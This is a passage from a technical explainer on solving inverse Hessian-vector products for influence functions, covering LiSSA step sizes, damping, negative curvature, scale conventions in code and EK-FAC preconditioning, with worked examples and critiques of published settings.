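They average 1,600 such values, each with a new vector and a new batch. Since G is an average of JᵀMJ, each value is an average of (Jg)ᵀM(Jg) over the batch. Their finite-difference method computes Jg using only forward passes, so estimating the trace doesn't require backpropagation. The standard error was below 4% of the estimate for four of the five models they measured, and 12% for Llama.

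To estimate the largest eigenvalue, they compress G into a much smaller matrix by random sketching. Let Φ be a matrix with d rows and p columns, filled with independent normal entries of mean 0 and variance 1/d. If d is large enough, the top eigenvalues of the d-by-d matrix ΦGΦᵀ are nearly the same as those of G, after a correction of Tr(G)/d. To compute each column of ΦGΦᵀ, they multiply G by one row of Φ, then multiply Φ by the result. A standard routine then finds the eigenvalues of the small matrix.

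They suggest d = 5,000. Storing Φ would take as much memory as 5,000 copies of the model, so their program regenerates its entries from a random seed each time they are used. They averaged each product over 50 texts cut to 256 tokens for the language models, and over 5,000 images for the image models. The estimate takes far more computation than a single LiSSA solve, but it can be reused for every later query on the same model.

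Power iteration is a simpler alternative. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by G, rescaling it to length one each time, until the vector points in the direction G stretches most. The factor by which G then lengthens the vector is the estimate of λmax. With exact products this estimate can't exceed the true value, so any error makes η too large. Aiming for η = 1/(λmax + λ) leaves room for this error, since the limit is 2/(λmax + λ).

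### Recommended settings for five models

Klochkov and Liu applied the recipe to two image classifiers with ImageNet data and to three language models with OpenWebText2, a collection of web text. They set C = 2, λ = 5 and T = 2/(ηλ), and rounded the results. The traces below are their average eigenvalues multiplied by the number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tr(G) | λmax | η | Minimum B | Minimum T |
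|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 14,500 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 20,400 | 470 | 0.002 | 5 | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 12,100 | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama 1 | 7 billion | 39,800 | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 573,000 | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

For language models, B counts tokens. All three minimum values of B are smaller than the number of tokens in an ordinary training text, so one text per step is enough to prevent divergence. This conclusion also assumes that the gradients for different tokens of the same text are mostly uncorrelated, which is plausible when gradients have billions of entries but might not hold for very repetitive text.

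The batch size of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like a mistake, because the formula gives 2 × 20,400/470, or about 90. The other four rows agree with the formula.

Some of the other estimates for the ResNets are doubtful too. Klochkov and Liu report the Frobenius norm of G, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, as 25,500 for ResNet-18 and 26,700 for ResNet-50. Both values are larger than the corresponding trace, which is impossible if G has no negative eigenvalues. The λmax estimate of 780 for OPT may be somewhat high. In a separate experiment on that model, Klochkov and Liu ran 1,000 steps with η = 0.003, which converges only if λmax is below about 660. That experiment used texts of 512 tokens, twice as long as those used for the estimate, which may explain the difference.

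These step counts are modest because Klochkov and Liu chose a large damping for demonstration. With λ = 0.01, a common value in the influence-function literature, the same formula gives about 54,000 steps for ResNet-18, 320,000 for Llama and 1.1 million for Mistral. A larger λ reduces the number of steps but changes the solution. Even at λ = 5, running T = 2/(ηλ) steps leaves e⁻², or about 14%, of the initial error along the flattest directions. Reducing this to 1% takes 2.3 times as many steps.

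Smaller batches remain possible with a smaller η. Repeating the calculation for a general step size shows that, under the same assumption, the variance stays bounded if

η < 2/(λmax + λ + C · Tr(G)/B).

For ResNet-18 with B = 1, this limit is about 0.00007, roughly 50 times smaller than 1/(λmax + λ). Single-example steps like those of Koh and Liang can therefore work on a deep network, but they need about 50 times as many steps.

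### Tests against the PBRF

To check the settings in practice, Klochkov and Liu compared LiSSA with the PBRF, the fine-tuning benchmark, on both ResNets. They chose 25 training images and 500 test images at random from ImageNet. For each training image, they ran LiSSA on its gradient with the settings in their table and took the dot product of the result with each test image's gradient. They then fine-tuned the network on the PBRF objective for the same training image, with a weight of ε = 10⁻⁸, and measured the change on each test image.

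Their scatter plots fall into three groups. For some training images, the two sets of values are nearly equal. For others, both are too close to zero to distinguish. For the rest, both methods give large values that disagree. Klochkov and Liu suggest that fine-tuning on these images moves the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because ε is so small that the parameters should hardly move unless the gradient is enormous. Noise in the LiSSA estimates could also cause the disagreement.

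LiSSA on ResNet-50 overflowed for one image, which Klochkov and Liu attribute to that image's large gradient. In exact arithmetic the recursion is linear, so a larger gradient only rescales the estimates and can't make a convergent run diverge. Their finite-difference products are not exactly linear for long vectors, so the gradient may still be responsible. But if they used the batch size of 5 from the table, it was also far smaller than their formula requires.

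The agreement in the first group is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the fine-tuning used the same η, B and T as LiSSA. For small changes in the parameters, SGD on the PBRF objective follows the same recursion as LiSSA, with −ε times the image's gradient on the right-hand side. If T is too small, both methods stop before converging in the same flat directions and still agree. The comparison is a good test of the linear approximation and the code, but testing whether T is large enough would require fine-tuning for many more steps than LiSSA uses.

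### The batch-size experiment

Klochkov and Liu tested the batch-size rule in a second experiment on ResNet-18. They ran LiSSA for 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 (the recommended minimum) and 10. They averaged ten runs with batches of 10, so that each step used 100 images in total, as many as a single run at the recommended minimum. To measure convergence, they correlated the influence scores of the 500 test images at different steps.

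The correlations approached 1 faster with batches of 100 and 200 than with ten averaged runs using batches of 10, even though the ten runs together used as many images per step as a batch of 100. This fits the theory, because averaging divides the variance by ten but doesn't change how each run behaves. The correlations measure only how quickly the scores settle, not whether they settle on the right values. The experiment also covers only one network, so it is better evidence that a minimum batch size exists than that the exact formula is right.

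### Tuning by trial and error

Many papers still follow Koh and Liang in choosing these settings by trial and error. *FT-NCFM* (2025), which uses influence scores to condense the training data of robot-control models, sets T = 50 because more steps brought diminishing returns, and B = 32 partly to fit in GPU memory. With its λ of 0.01, 50 steps complete about 40% of the solution along the flattest directions even at η = 1, which is safe only if λmax is below about 2. The diminishing returns may simply reflect slow convergence along those directions.

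*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) rescales G to make the series converge and stops when two successive estimates are close enough, or after 10,000 steps. In the unscaled form of the recursion, the difference between successive estimates is the residual, so the stopping rule has the same weakness as a residual test in CG.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several attribution methods, including LiSSA's scale and number of steps. They used a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models. Most methods were sensitive to at least some settings, and the best values differed between datasets and models. Tuning against the LDS is rarely practical, because it requires retraining the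 model many times, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

Their default settings for LiSSA were a scale of 5 (η = 0.2), T = 1,000, B = 50 and λ = 0.001. This η works only if λmax is below about 10, so it would fail on all five models in the table above. Where it converges, 1,000 steps complete only 18% of the solution along the flattest directions. A poor score with these defaults could therefore come from an unfinished solve rather than from influence functions themselves.

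In their work on better iHVPs, Wang and colleagues tried step sizes from 1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten. The best value was 1 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Concrete, a small regression dataset. The LDS was very sensitive to the choice, as the theory predicts, because a step size ten times too large is likely to exceed the limit and one ten times too small needs ten times as many steps.

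The step size η was chosen without using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The quadratic q(u) that LiSSA minimises was recorded for each candidate η, and the one with the lowest average q over the last ten steps was kept. This method needs no retraining. It also works for the batch size B and the number of steps T, because none of these three settings changes the minimum of q. It can't be used to choose the damping λ, because changing λ changes q itself. Flat directions also have little effect on q, so two settings with almost the same q can still produce different influence scores.

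### Rescaling by the spectral radius

Attari, Fan and Royset (2026), in *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks*, avoid the search for η by rescaling the matrix. Their model forecasts traffic on 318 stretches of freeway around Sacramento and has about 10.5 million parameters. They first estimate the spectral radius ρ of the Hessian, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, using 40 steps of power iteration with 12 batches per step. They then run the recursion with a step size of 1 on

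H/ρ + dI, with d = 0.05.

If H has no negative eigenvalues, as they assume, the eigenvalues of this matrix lie between d and 1 + d. Each step then multiplies the error by at most 1 − d, or 0.95. As they emphasise in their theorem, this rate doesn't depend on the condition number of H, because the damping grows with the largest eigenvalue. Undoing the rescaling gives ordinary LiSSA with η = 1/ρ and λ = dρ, so 1 − d is the same factor as 1 − ηλ. The method fixes the number of steps in advance, and the damping varies with ρ.

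Attari and colleagues use 400 steps, three runs and batches of 256. They choose the batch size by comparing the results of independent runs, which should differ by less than 8% of their average length and in fact differed by 3–4%. This is a practical way to measure sampling noise without estimating the trace, but it can't detect truncation error, because all the runs stop after the same number of steps. Truncation error is negligible here, since 0.95⁴⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁹. Just 90 steps would have reduced it to 1%, below the sampling noise, and the remaining steps would have been better used for more runs.

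With only about 2,500 training examples, CG might have been a better choice. Three LiSSA runs of 400 steps with batches of 256 process about 307,000 examples, or 122 passes through the training set. The damped system has a condition number of 21, so the CG bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after 12 matrix-vector products, each over the full training set and therefore free of sampling noise.

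## Negative curvature and damping

CG and LiSSA both need a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. The Hessian of a trained network usually has some negative eigenvalues and many close to zero. With negative eigenvalues, LiSSA diverges and CG loses its guarantees. Eigenvalues near zero slow both solvers. Damping fixes both problems, but it also changes the influence scores and can reverse their sign.

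### Where negative and near-zero eigenvalues come from

H is the sum of G and an error term, in which the network's prediction errors multiply its second derivatives. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature in H must come from the error term. The two-weight network from earlier, which predicts ab, has a = 2, b = 1 and an error of e = 1. Its G has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), with eigenvalues 5 and 0. Its error term has rows (0, e) and (e, 0), with eigenvalues e and −e. H has eigenvalues of about 5.85 and −0.85. If training continued until e reached zero, H would equal G and the negative eigenvalue would rise to zero.

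H has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum of the loss, so a negative eigenvalue means that training stopped where the loss could still fall. For example, the Hessian of Koh and Liang's small convolutional network had negative eigenvalues, and another 500,000 training iterations reduced the network's loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

An L2 penalty in the training loss adds the same positive number to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so a strong penalty can remove negative curvature. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* tests this on a fully connected MNIST network, using the Lanczos algorithm, which finds extreme eigenvalues from Hessian-vector products. With cross-entropy, a strong enough penalty left no negative values among the 500 eigenvalues of largest magnitude. With squared error, the required penalty seemed to be outside the usable range. The test covered only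 those 500 eigenvalues, so negative ones smaller in magnitude could remain in both cases.

Near-zero eigenvalues have a different cause, the limited rank of G. Each training example adds to G a matrix whose rank is at most the number of network outputs, or one less for a softmax classifier. The MNIST network of Wang and colleagues has about 567,000 parameters, 6,144 training images and ten classes. Its G therefore has at most 6,144 × 9 = 55,296 nonzero eigenvalues, and at least 90% of its eigenvalues are exactly zero.

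For large language models, this count is less informative because the training data contain so many tokens, but measured spectra lead to a similar conclusion. Klochkov and Liu estimated that the average eigenvalue of G for OPT 1.3B is 0.0000093, while the largest is about 780. Since no eigenvalue of G is negative, the share above any threshold can't exceed the average divided by that threshold. Fewer than 0.1% of OPT's eigenvalues can exceed 0.01, a common choice of λ. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.06% for Llama and 0.8% for Mistral.

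### LiSSA and CG with one negative eigenvalue

Suppose the last eigenvalue of the running example is −0.1 instead of 0.1, so that H = diag(10, 1, −0.1). With v = (1, 1, 1), the exact solution is s = (0.1, 1, −10). The score of the training example with gradient g = (5, 0, −0.1) changes from −0.5 to 1.5.

With η = 0.1, LiSSA multiplies the error in the third entry by 1 − 0.1 × (−0.1) = 1.01 at every step. The table, computed with exact products, compares this entry with its value in the original example.

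| Steps | Third entry, eigenvalue 0.1 | Third entry, eigenvalue −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 6.34 | 17.0 |
| 460 | 9.90 | 962 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | about 210,000 |
| exact solution | 10 | −10 |

The estimate for the negative eigenvalue moves away from the correct value from the start. For the first ten steps, it is also hard to distinguish from the estimate for the positive eigenvalue, because both initially grow by about η per step.

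A smaller η only slows the growth. With η = 0.001, the third entry is 6.5 after 5,000 steps, which looks ordinary. A user who tunes the scale until the series seems to converge, as Koh and Liang suggest, can therefore accept a run that is diverging too slowly to notice.

CG has a different problem, because the quadratic q(u) that it minimises now decreases without bound along the third axis. On the modified example, the first two steps take u to (0.28, 0.28, 0.28) and then (0.08, 2.43, 2.71), and q falls as it should, from 0 to −0.41 and then −2.61. But the loss surface curves downward along the third search direction, d = (−0.004, 0.37, 3.31), where dᵀHd = −0.96. CG divides by dᵀHd to get the step length α, so α is negative too, at −3.84. CG therefore steps backwards along d, and q rises to 4.45.

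In this example the backward step lands on (0.1, 1, −10). The algebra that makes the search directions conjugate doesn't require positive eigenvalues, so in exact arithmetic CG can still finish in p steps. But a solve on a large network stops long before step p, and its intermediate estimates are no longer guaranteed to improve at each step. CG can also break down. For H = diag(1, −1) and v = (1, 1), the solution is (1, −1), but the first direction has dᵀHd = 0, so computing α means dividing by zero. If dᵀHd is close to zero, the step is very large.

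Optimisation programs often check the sign of dᵀHd and stop when it is negative. On the modified example, this rule makes the solver return its estimate after two steps, giving a score of 0.15 instead of 1.5. The rule is sensible in training, where any downhill step is useful, but computing an influence score requires solving the system, and stopping early leaves it unsolved.

### How damping reverses a sign

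Adding λ = 0.2 to every eigenvalue gives H + λI = diag(10.2, 1.2, 0.1). All three entries are positive, so CG's guarantees hold again. LiSSA with η = 0.1 now multiplies the error in the third entry by 0.99 per step and converges. The solution is (0.098, 0.83, 10). Damping therefore changes the third entry of the solution from −10 to 10 and the influence score from 1.5 to −0.51.

The size of this entry depends almost entirely on λ:

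| λ | Third eigenvalue after damping | Third entry of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −10 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −20 |
| 0.09 | −0.01 | −100 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Damping that is too weak to make a negative eigenvalue positive is worse than none, because it moves the eigenvalue closer to zero, which makes the solution larger while LiSSA still diverges. If λ only slightly exceeds the eigenvalue's magnitude, the solution is just as large but has the opposite sign. A safe λ must therefore be well above the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. Power iteration on cI − H, where c is at least the largest eigenvalue of H, can find that eigenvalue. Klochkov and Liu note that negative eigenvalues in real networks are not necessarily small, so the required λ can be much larger than most of the positive eigenvalues.

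Neither −10 nor +10 predicts how far retraining would move the parameters along the third axis, but +10 has the right sign. Along this axis, the trained parameters sit near the top of a ridge. Reweighting a training example tilts the ridge slightly, and the undamped formula calculates where its top moves. The top moves towards the raised side, but training would move the parameters downhill, in the opposite direction. The damped solution has the sign of the downhill movement because the penalty on leaving θ̂ turns the ridge into a shallow bowl. Its length is still arbitrary, since it depends on how far λ exceeds 0.1.

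Damping can still work well when negative curvature is mild. Koh and Liang checked the damped CG scores for their convolutional network by deleting each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and continuing training for 30,000 steps. Predicted and actual changes in the test loss had a correlation of 0.86. They argue that near a minimum the formula gives the effect of one Newton step on the reweighted loss, plus a constant shared by all training examples, which would leave the ranking of examples intact even though training has not converged. But the network was very small, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

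### Gauss-Newton and squared systems

Replacing H with G removes the negative eigenvalues, so λ no longer has to be large enough to offset them. G computed on a random batch also has no negative eigenvalues, whereas H computed on a batch can have them even when the full H does not. Using G therefore removes one cause of instability, but LiSSA can still diverge from sampling noise when batches are too small.

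Another option is to square the system by multiplying both sides of Hs = v by H, which gives H²s = Hv. The eigenvalues of H² are the squares of those of H, so none is negative, and the solution is unchanged if H is invertible. The two-weight network is small enough to compare all of these systems by hand, using its training gradient, (1, 2), as v.

| System | Solution | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
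| Hs = v | (0.4, 0.2) | undefined, since H is not positive definite |
| (H + I)s = v | (−1, 1) | 47 |
| (G + I)s = v | (0.17, 0.33) | 6 |
| H²s = Hv | (0.4, 0.2) | 47 |

The damped Hessian gives the most extreme vector because λ = 1 is only slightly above the threshold of 0.85. This leaves the direction of negative curvature with an eigenvalue of 0.15, the smallest in the system, so that direction dominates the solution.

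Squaring the system squares the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalue magnitudes. In the modified running example, this ratio rises from 100 to 10,000. With the best step size, LiSSA then takes about 23,000 steps to reduce the error to 1%, and each step requires two Hessian-vector products. On H + 0.2I, it takes about 235 steps with one product each.

The p-LiSSA algorithm from *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* solves a squared system restricted to a chosen subset of the parameters, typically 10%. Let H_J be the columns of H for that subset. The algorithm runs the recursion on H_JᵀH_J with H_Jᵀv on the right-hand side, which yields the change in those parameters that best satisfies the full system in the least-squares sense. If the estimates diverge, it halves the step size and restarts. This rule is sound for a matrix with only positive eigenvalues,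 but not for ordinary LiSSA on H.

Restricting the parameters matters because squaring the eigenvalues doesn't help with flat directions. An eigenvalue of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, and an eigenvalue of zero stays zero. Leaving out columns of the matrix never reduces its smallest singular value, and a good choice of subset increases it. The paper scores blocks of parameters by the size of the gradient and an estimate of the local curvature, or, to save computation, by the gradient or the activations alone. The restriction also changes the problem, because the solution is now the change to this subset that best offsets the gradient when all other parameters stay fixed.

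In a comparison on models with 5,000 to 20 million parameters, p-LiSSA had an average relative residual of 0.039, while CG, the best of the other solvers, had 0.379. These numbers are not comparable because the residual is ‖H_JᵀH_Ju − H_Jᵀv‖/‖v‖ for p-LiSSA and ‖Hu − v‖/‖v‖ for the other solvers. When v lies along flat directions, H_Jᵀv is tiny, so the p-LiSSA formula gives a small residual even for a useless answer. In the modified example with v = (0, 0, 1) and all parameters included, the zero vector has a residual of 0.1 by the p-LiSSA formula and 1 by the other.

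The paper also tests its method by removing whole classes from trained models. On CIFAR-10, the edited ResNet-18 had 85.87% accuracy on the remaining classes, compared with 84.50% for the ordinary influence update and 85.86% for retraining. This is a good result for model editing, but it doesn't separate the effect of the solver from the effect of choosing which parameters to change.

The main claimed advantage of p-LiSSA is that it avoids the bias of damping, but this helps only if the undamped solution is useful. Along a direction of negative curvature, that solution describes how a maximum of the loss moves. The paper's error bound relative to retraining assumes that the loss is strongly convex near the trained parameters, which rules out the negative eigenvalues that motivated the squared system. For scoring training examples, G with damping seems the better choice because it has a clear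 target in the PBRF and converges faster.

### Damping as a filter

Damping also matters when no eigenvalue is negative. Let aⱼ be the eigenvalues of G, wⱼ its eigenvectors of length one, and cⱼ the component of v along wⱼ. The damped solution is

(G + λI)⁻¹v = Σⱼ [cⱼ/(aⱼ + λ)] wⱼ.

Damping changes the weight of each direction with curvature aⱼ from 1/aⱼ to 1/(aⱼ + λ), so it keeps a fraction aⱼ/(aⱼ + λ) of the undamped component. It hardly affects directions with curvature well above λ and strongly suppresses those with curvature well below it. In the original running example, with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1, the fractions and the score of the usual training example are as follows.

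| λ | Steep | Middle | Flat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | −0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 91% | 50% | −0.005 |
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0049 |

The score changes sign at λ ≈ 0.102, close to the smallest eigenvalue, so a researcher using λ = 0.01 and another using λ = 1 would disagree about whether this example is helpful or harmful. Solver error plays no part in this, because every row uses the exact solution of its damped system.

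When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the matrix is almost λI and the solution is almost v/λ. Curvature then no longer affects the ranking of training examples, which is the same as ranking them by plain dot products between gradients. In the last row, 0.0049 is the dot product, 4.9, divided by λ = 1,000.

A very small λ brings the solution close to the undamped one, but the number of LiSSA steps grows as 1/λ, and any part of v that lies along flat directions makes s very long. Along directions in which G is exactly zero, the part of s can be as large as 1/λ times that of v, but it does not affect any training example's score. Moving the parameters along such a direction leaves the network's predictions on all training examples, and therefore their losses, unchanged to first order, so each training gradient is perpendicular to it. The directions that matter are those with small but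 positive curvature. If the solver uses G for a fixed subsample, directions with zero curvature can also affect scores, because the remaining training examples can have gradients along directions that are flat for the subsample.

No theory determines the right value of λ. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a matrix but still have to choose a similar parameter. They sample parameters near the trained ones and measure how the losses on two examples vary together. A penalty of (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² keeps the samples nearby and plays the same role as damping. Because they sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, γ corresponds to nλ. To leading order, their score is the damped influence score. They acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to choose γ.

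### Ten facts and their paraphrases

Klochkov and Liu use the filter to explain why using curvature might improve on plain dot products in language models. They multiply the damped solution by λ, which doesn't affect rankings and gives each direction the weight λ/(aⱼ + λ). This weight is close to 1 for flat directions and close to 0 for steep ones. Principal component analysis does the reverse, keeping the directions with the most variation and discarding the rest.

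Because G for cross-entropy is an average over gradients, its steep directions are those that appear in the gradients of many texts. Klochkov and Liu suggest that these directions reflect general features such as grammar and sentence structure, while flatter ones reflect specific content. If so, damped influence scores should be better than dot products at ignoring what any two English sentences have in common.

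To test this, they had Claude 3 Opus write ten sentences about well-known facts, such as the first Moon landing and the founding of the United Nations, along with a paraphrase of each. They computed the gradient of OPT 1.3B's next-word loss on each of the 20 sentences, then compared every pair of sentences by gradient similarity and influence similarity. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the two gradients. Influence similarity replaces each dot product x · y in the cosine with xᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y, which they computed using LiSSA with λ = 5 and batches of four texts with 512 tokens each.

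Unrelated sentences generally had lower influence similarity than gradient similarity, which made each fact's paraphrase easier to distinguish from them. This fits the idea that inverting the curvature removes what all sentences have in common. Klochkov and Liu compare the inversion to TF-IDF, a search technique that gives less weight to words found in many documents, and prove that the two coincide in a certain form for a simple model that ignores word order.

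The experiment is suggestive, but it can't show that the scores reflect meaning, because the paraphrases keep most of the names, dates and numbers of the originals. Sentences about the same fact therefore share rare words, and a TF-IDF-like score would match them from those words alone. Pairs that share a name but state different facts would have been a useful control. The step size may also have been too large, as noted earlier, and the experiment did not include a comparison of the scores with retraining.

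The large damping value, λ = 5, also limits the conclusion. The average eigenvalue and the number of parameters imply that at most about 2,400 of OPT's 1.3 billion eigenvalues exceed 5. Only those directions lose more than half their weight relative to a plain dot product. The test therefore shows, at most, that suppressing a few thousand steep directions helps. It doesn't test whether the relative weights of the many flatter directions are right, because such a large λ makes those weights nearly equal.

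### Early stopping as hidden damping

A LiSSA run that stops too soon has an effect similar to a larger λ. Starting from zero, T steps with exact products give a direction with eigenvalue a the weight

[1 − (1 − ηb)^T]/b, where b = a + λ.

For small ηb, (1 − ηb)^T is approximately exp(−ηTb), so the weight is approximately

[1 − exp(−ηTb)]/b.

In a steep direction, where ηTb is large, the exponential vanishes and the weight is 1/b, as it should be. In a flat direction, where ηTb is much smaller than 1, the numerator is about ηTb and the weight is about ηT. The simpler expression

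1/(b + 1/(ηT))

has the same two limits. Between them it is somewhat too small, by at most about 23%. Substituting it in every direction gives

u_T ≈ (G + (λ + 1/(ηT))I)⁻¹v.

Stopping after T steps therefore acts roughly like adding damping of 1/(ηT), as Wang and colleagues show with the same argument. The original running example, with η = 0.1 and no explicit damping, provides a check on this approximation.

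| Steps T | Extra damping 1/(ηT) | LiSSA estimate | Exact solution with that damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | (0.10, 0.65, 0.96) | (0.09, 0.50, 0.91) |
| 100 | 0.1 | (0.10, 1.00, 6.34) | (0.10, 0.91, 5.00) |
| 460 | 0.022 | (0.10, 1.00, 9.90) | (0.10, 0.98, 8.21) |

The approximation captures the pattern but overstates the error for long runs, because LiSSA's remaining error shrinks exponentially with T, while 1/(ηT) shrinks only in proportion to 1/T.

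The rule is most useful as a quick check on published settings. A paper's stated λ is close to the damping actually applied only if the hidden damping, 1/(ηT), is much smaller than λ. For example, the default settings in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* imply a hidden damping of 0.005, five times the stated λ. Klochkov and Liu recommend T = 2/(ηλ), which implies a hidden damping of λ/2, so their nominal λ of 5 behaves more like 7.5 in the flattest directions.

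Hidden damping also explains how LiSSA can return plausible vectors for a Hessian with negative eigenvalues. In the modified example, 50 steps with η = 0.1 correspond to extra damping of 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.1. The formula gives a third entry of 10, and LiSSA gives 6.4. At 100 steps, the hidden damping is 0.1, which exactly cancels the negative eigenvalue, so the formula has no finite value. LiSSA's estimate keeps growing with further steps, so a short run can look better behaved than a long one.

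Wang and colleagues use the same relation to choose λ. Gradient descent also makes little progress along flat directions before training stops, so the length of training suggests a natural amount of damping. They take this value from SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues that estimates influence by following the training run in several segments. For each segment, λ is 1 divided by the product of the training step size and the number of training steps. Their MNIST network trained for 20 epochs, split into three segments of 640 steps. With momentum, the effective step size was 0.3, which gives λ = 1/(0.3 × 640) ≈ 0.0052. For a FashionMNIST network trained for only three epochs with a third of the step size, λ was 0.10, about 20 times as large. The advantage of this choice is that λ depends on how the model was trained and not on what makes the solver converge.

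### Scale and damping in code

The damping parameter of a LiSSA program is not always λ. Programs modelled on the one that Koh and Liang released usually take a scale s and a damping d. A common form of the update is

u ← v + (1 − d)u − Hu/s,

with a division of the final u by s. At convergence, u no longer changes, so

(H/s + dI)u = v.

Multiplying by s gives (H + s·d·I)u = sv, and the final division leaves

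u/s = (H + s·d·I)⁻¹v.

The step size is η = 1/s, and the true damping is λ = s·d. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* gives an equivalent recursion with the same limit and 1/s as the step size.

This convention ties the damping to the step size. Suppose a run with s = 10 and d = 0.01 diverges, and the user raises s to 1,000 to make the steps smaller. This also raises the true damping from 0.1 to 10. If a negative eigenvalue caused the divergence, the added damping can stop it, which smaller steps alone could not. The user may then conclude that the step size was the problem, although the larger damping changed the system being solved. Scores from two models with the same d but different scales are also not comparable, because their true damping differs.

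Darkon, an open-source library for influence functions, divides the Hessian-vector product by its scale parameter. Its defaults are a scale of 10,000, a damping of 0.01 and 10,000 steps. If the damping enters as in the update above, the true λ is 100, which would make the scores close to plain dot products for many small networks. If it enters as an ordinary λ of 0.01, early stopping adds hidden damping of 1/(ηT) = 1. In both cases the effective damping is at least 100 times the configured value.

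CG has no scale parameter, so a damping of 0.01 normally means λ = 0.01. Copying that value into a LiSSA program can change λ by a factor of s. A one-parameter test shows which convention a program uses. With H = 1, v = 1, s = 10 and a damping setting of d = 0.1, a converged run returns 0.5 if λ = s·d and about 0.91 if λ = d.

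## Preconditioned and modified solvers

LiSSA is slow because it uses the same step size in every direction. Preconditioning corrects this by multiplying each step by an easy-to-compute approximate inverse of the curvature matrix, effectively giving each direction its own step size. Other modifications reduce the sampling noise or use a recursion that converges faster, and one recent method solves the system directly.

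### Preconditioning the running example

Let P be a matrix that resembles H but is easy to invert. The preconditioned recursion is

u ← u − ηP⁻¹(Hu − v).

The iterate u stops changing only when Hu = v, so the preconditioner P affects the speed of convergence but not the solution. The speed depends on the eigenvalues of P⁻¹H. If P were exactly H, they would all be 1, and a single step with η = 1 would reach the solution.

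P can be a rough approximation of H. For H = diag(10, 1, 0.1), take P = diag(8, 0.8, 0.125), whose diagonal entries are off by 20–25%. The eigenvalues of P⁻¹H are 1.25, 1.25 and 0.8, so κ falls from 100 to about 1.6. With η = 1, each step multiplies the three errors by −0.25, −0.25 and 0.2. The last column again shows the score of the training example with gradient g = (5, 0, −0.1).

| Steps | Estimate u | Score u · g |
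|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.125, 1.25, 8.00) | −0.18 |
| 2 | (0.094, 0.94, 9.60) | −0.49 |
| 3 | (0.102, 1.02, 9.92) | −0.48 |
| 4 | (0.100, 1.00, 9.98) | −0.50 |
| exact | (0.1, 1, 10) | −0.5 |

The score has the right sign after one step, whereas the plain recursion needed 69 steps to reach zero. The third entry is within 1% of its correct value after three steps instead of 460.

Larger errors in P do more harm, and their effect depends on whether P underestimates or overestimates the curvature. If the third entry of P were 0.01, a tenfold underestimate, each step with η = 1 would multiply the third component of the error by −9, and η would again have to be below 0.2 to avoid divergence. If the entry were 10, a hundredfold overestimate, the factor would be 0.99, and convergence would be as slow as without preconditioning.

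CG can use a preconditioner too. The algorithm stays the same except that P⁻¹ρ replaces the residual ρ when CG forms a search direction, and ρᵀP⁻¹ρ replaces ρᵀρ in the formulas for α and β. With the P above, the convergence bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after 3 steps instead of 27. CG finishes in two steps here because P⁻¹H has only two distinct eigenvalues. Preconditioned CG still needs the same matrix at every step, so it has to use the full dataset or a fixed subsample.

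### ASTRA and its EK-FAC preconditioner

A diagonal P works here because H is diagonal. The curvature matrix of a real network has large off-diagonal entries, so a good preconditioner must capture some of them. Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper on better iHVPs introduced ASTRA, which combines LiSSA with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of G. Researchers often use EK-FAC on its own instead of an iterative solver.

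EK-FAC ignores all interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights on one example is the outer product of the layer's input a and the derivative b of the loss with respect to the layer's output. EK-FAC treats a and b as independent, so it can approximate the layer's block of G with two small matrices, the average of aaᵀ and the average of bbᵀ. It computes b for labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The second layer of the MNIST network mentioned earlier has 512 inputs, a bias and 256 outputs, or 131,328 parameters. Its block of G has 17 billion entries, while the two small matrices have about 329,000 in total.

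To multiply a vector by (P + λI)⁻¹, a program handles each layer separately:

1. Reshape the layer's part of the vector into a matrix and rotate it into the eigenvectors of the two small matrices.
2. Divide each entry by its estimated curvature plus λ. The estimate is the average squared gradient along that direction, measured on the training data.
3. Rotate the result back.

Collecting the averages takes a backward pass over the training set, and finding the eigenvectors takes additional computation. Both happen once per model, and every query can reuse the results.

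The ASTRA update is

u ← u − η(P + λI)⁻¹[(Gₜ + λI)u − v],

where Gₜ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a fresh random batch and P is the EK-FAC approximation. The method allows different damping in the two places, but Wang and colleagues set both to λ.

Starting from u = 0, the bracket is −v, so the first step with η = 1 gives

u = (P + λI)⁻¹v.

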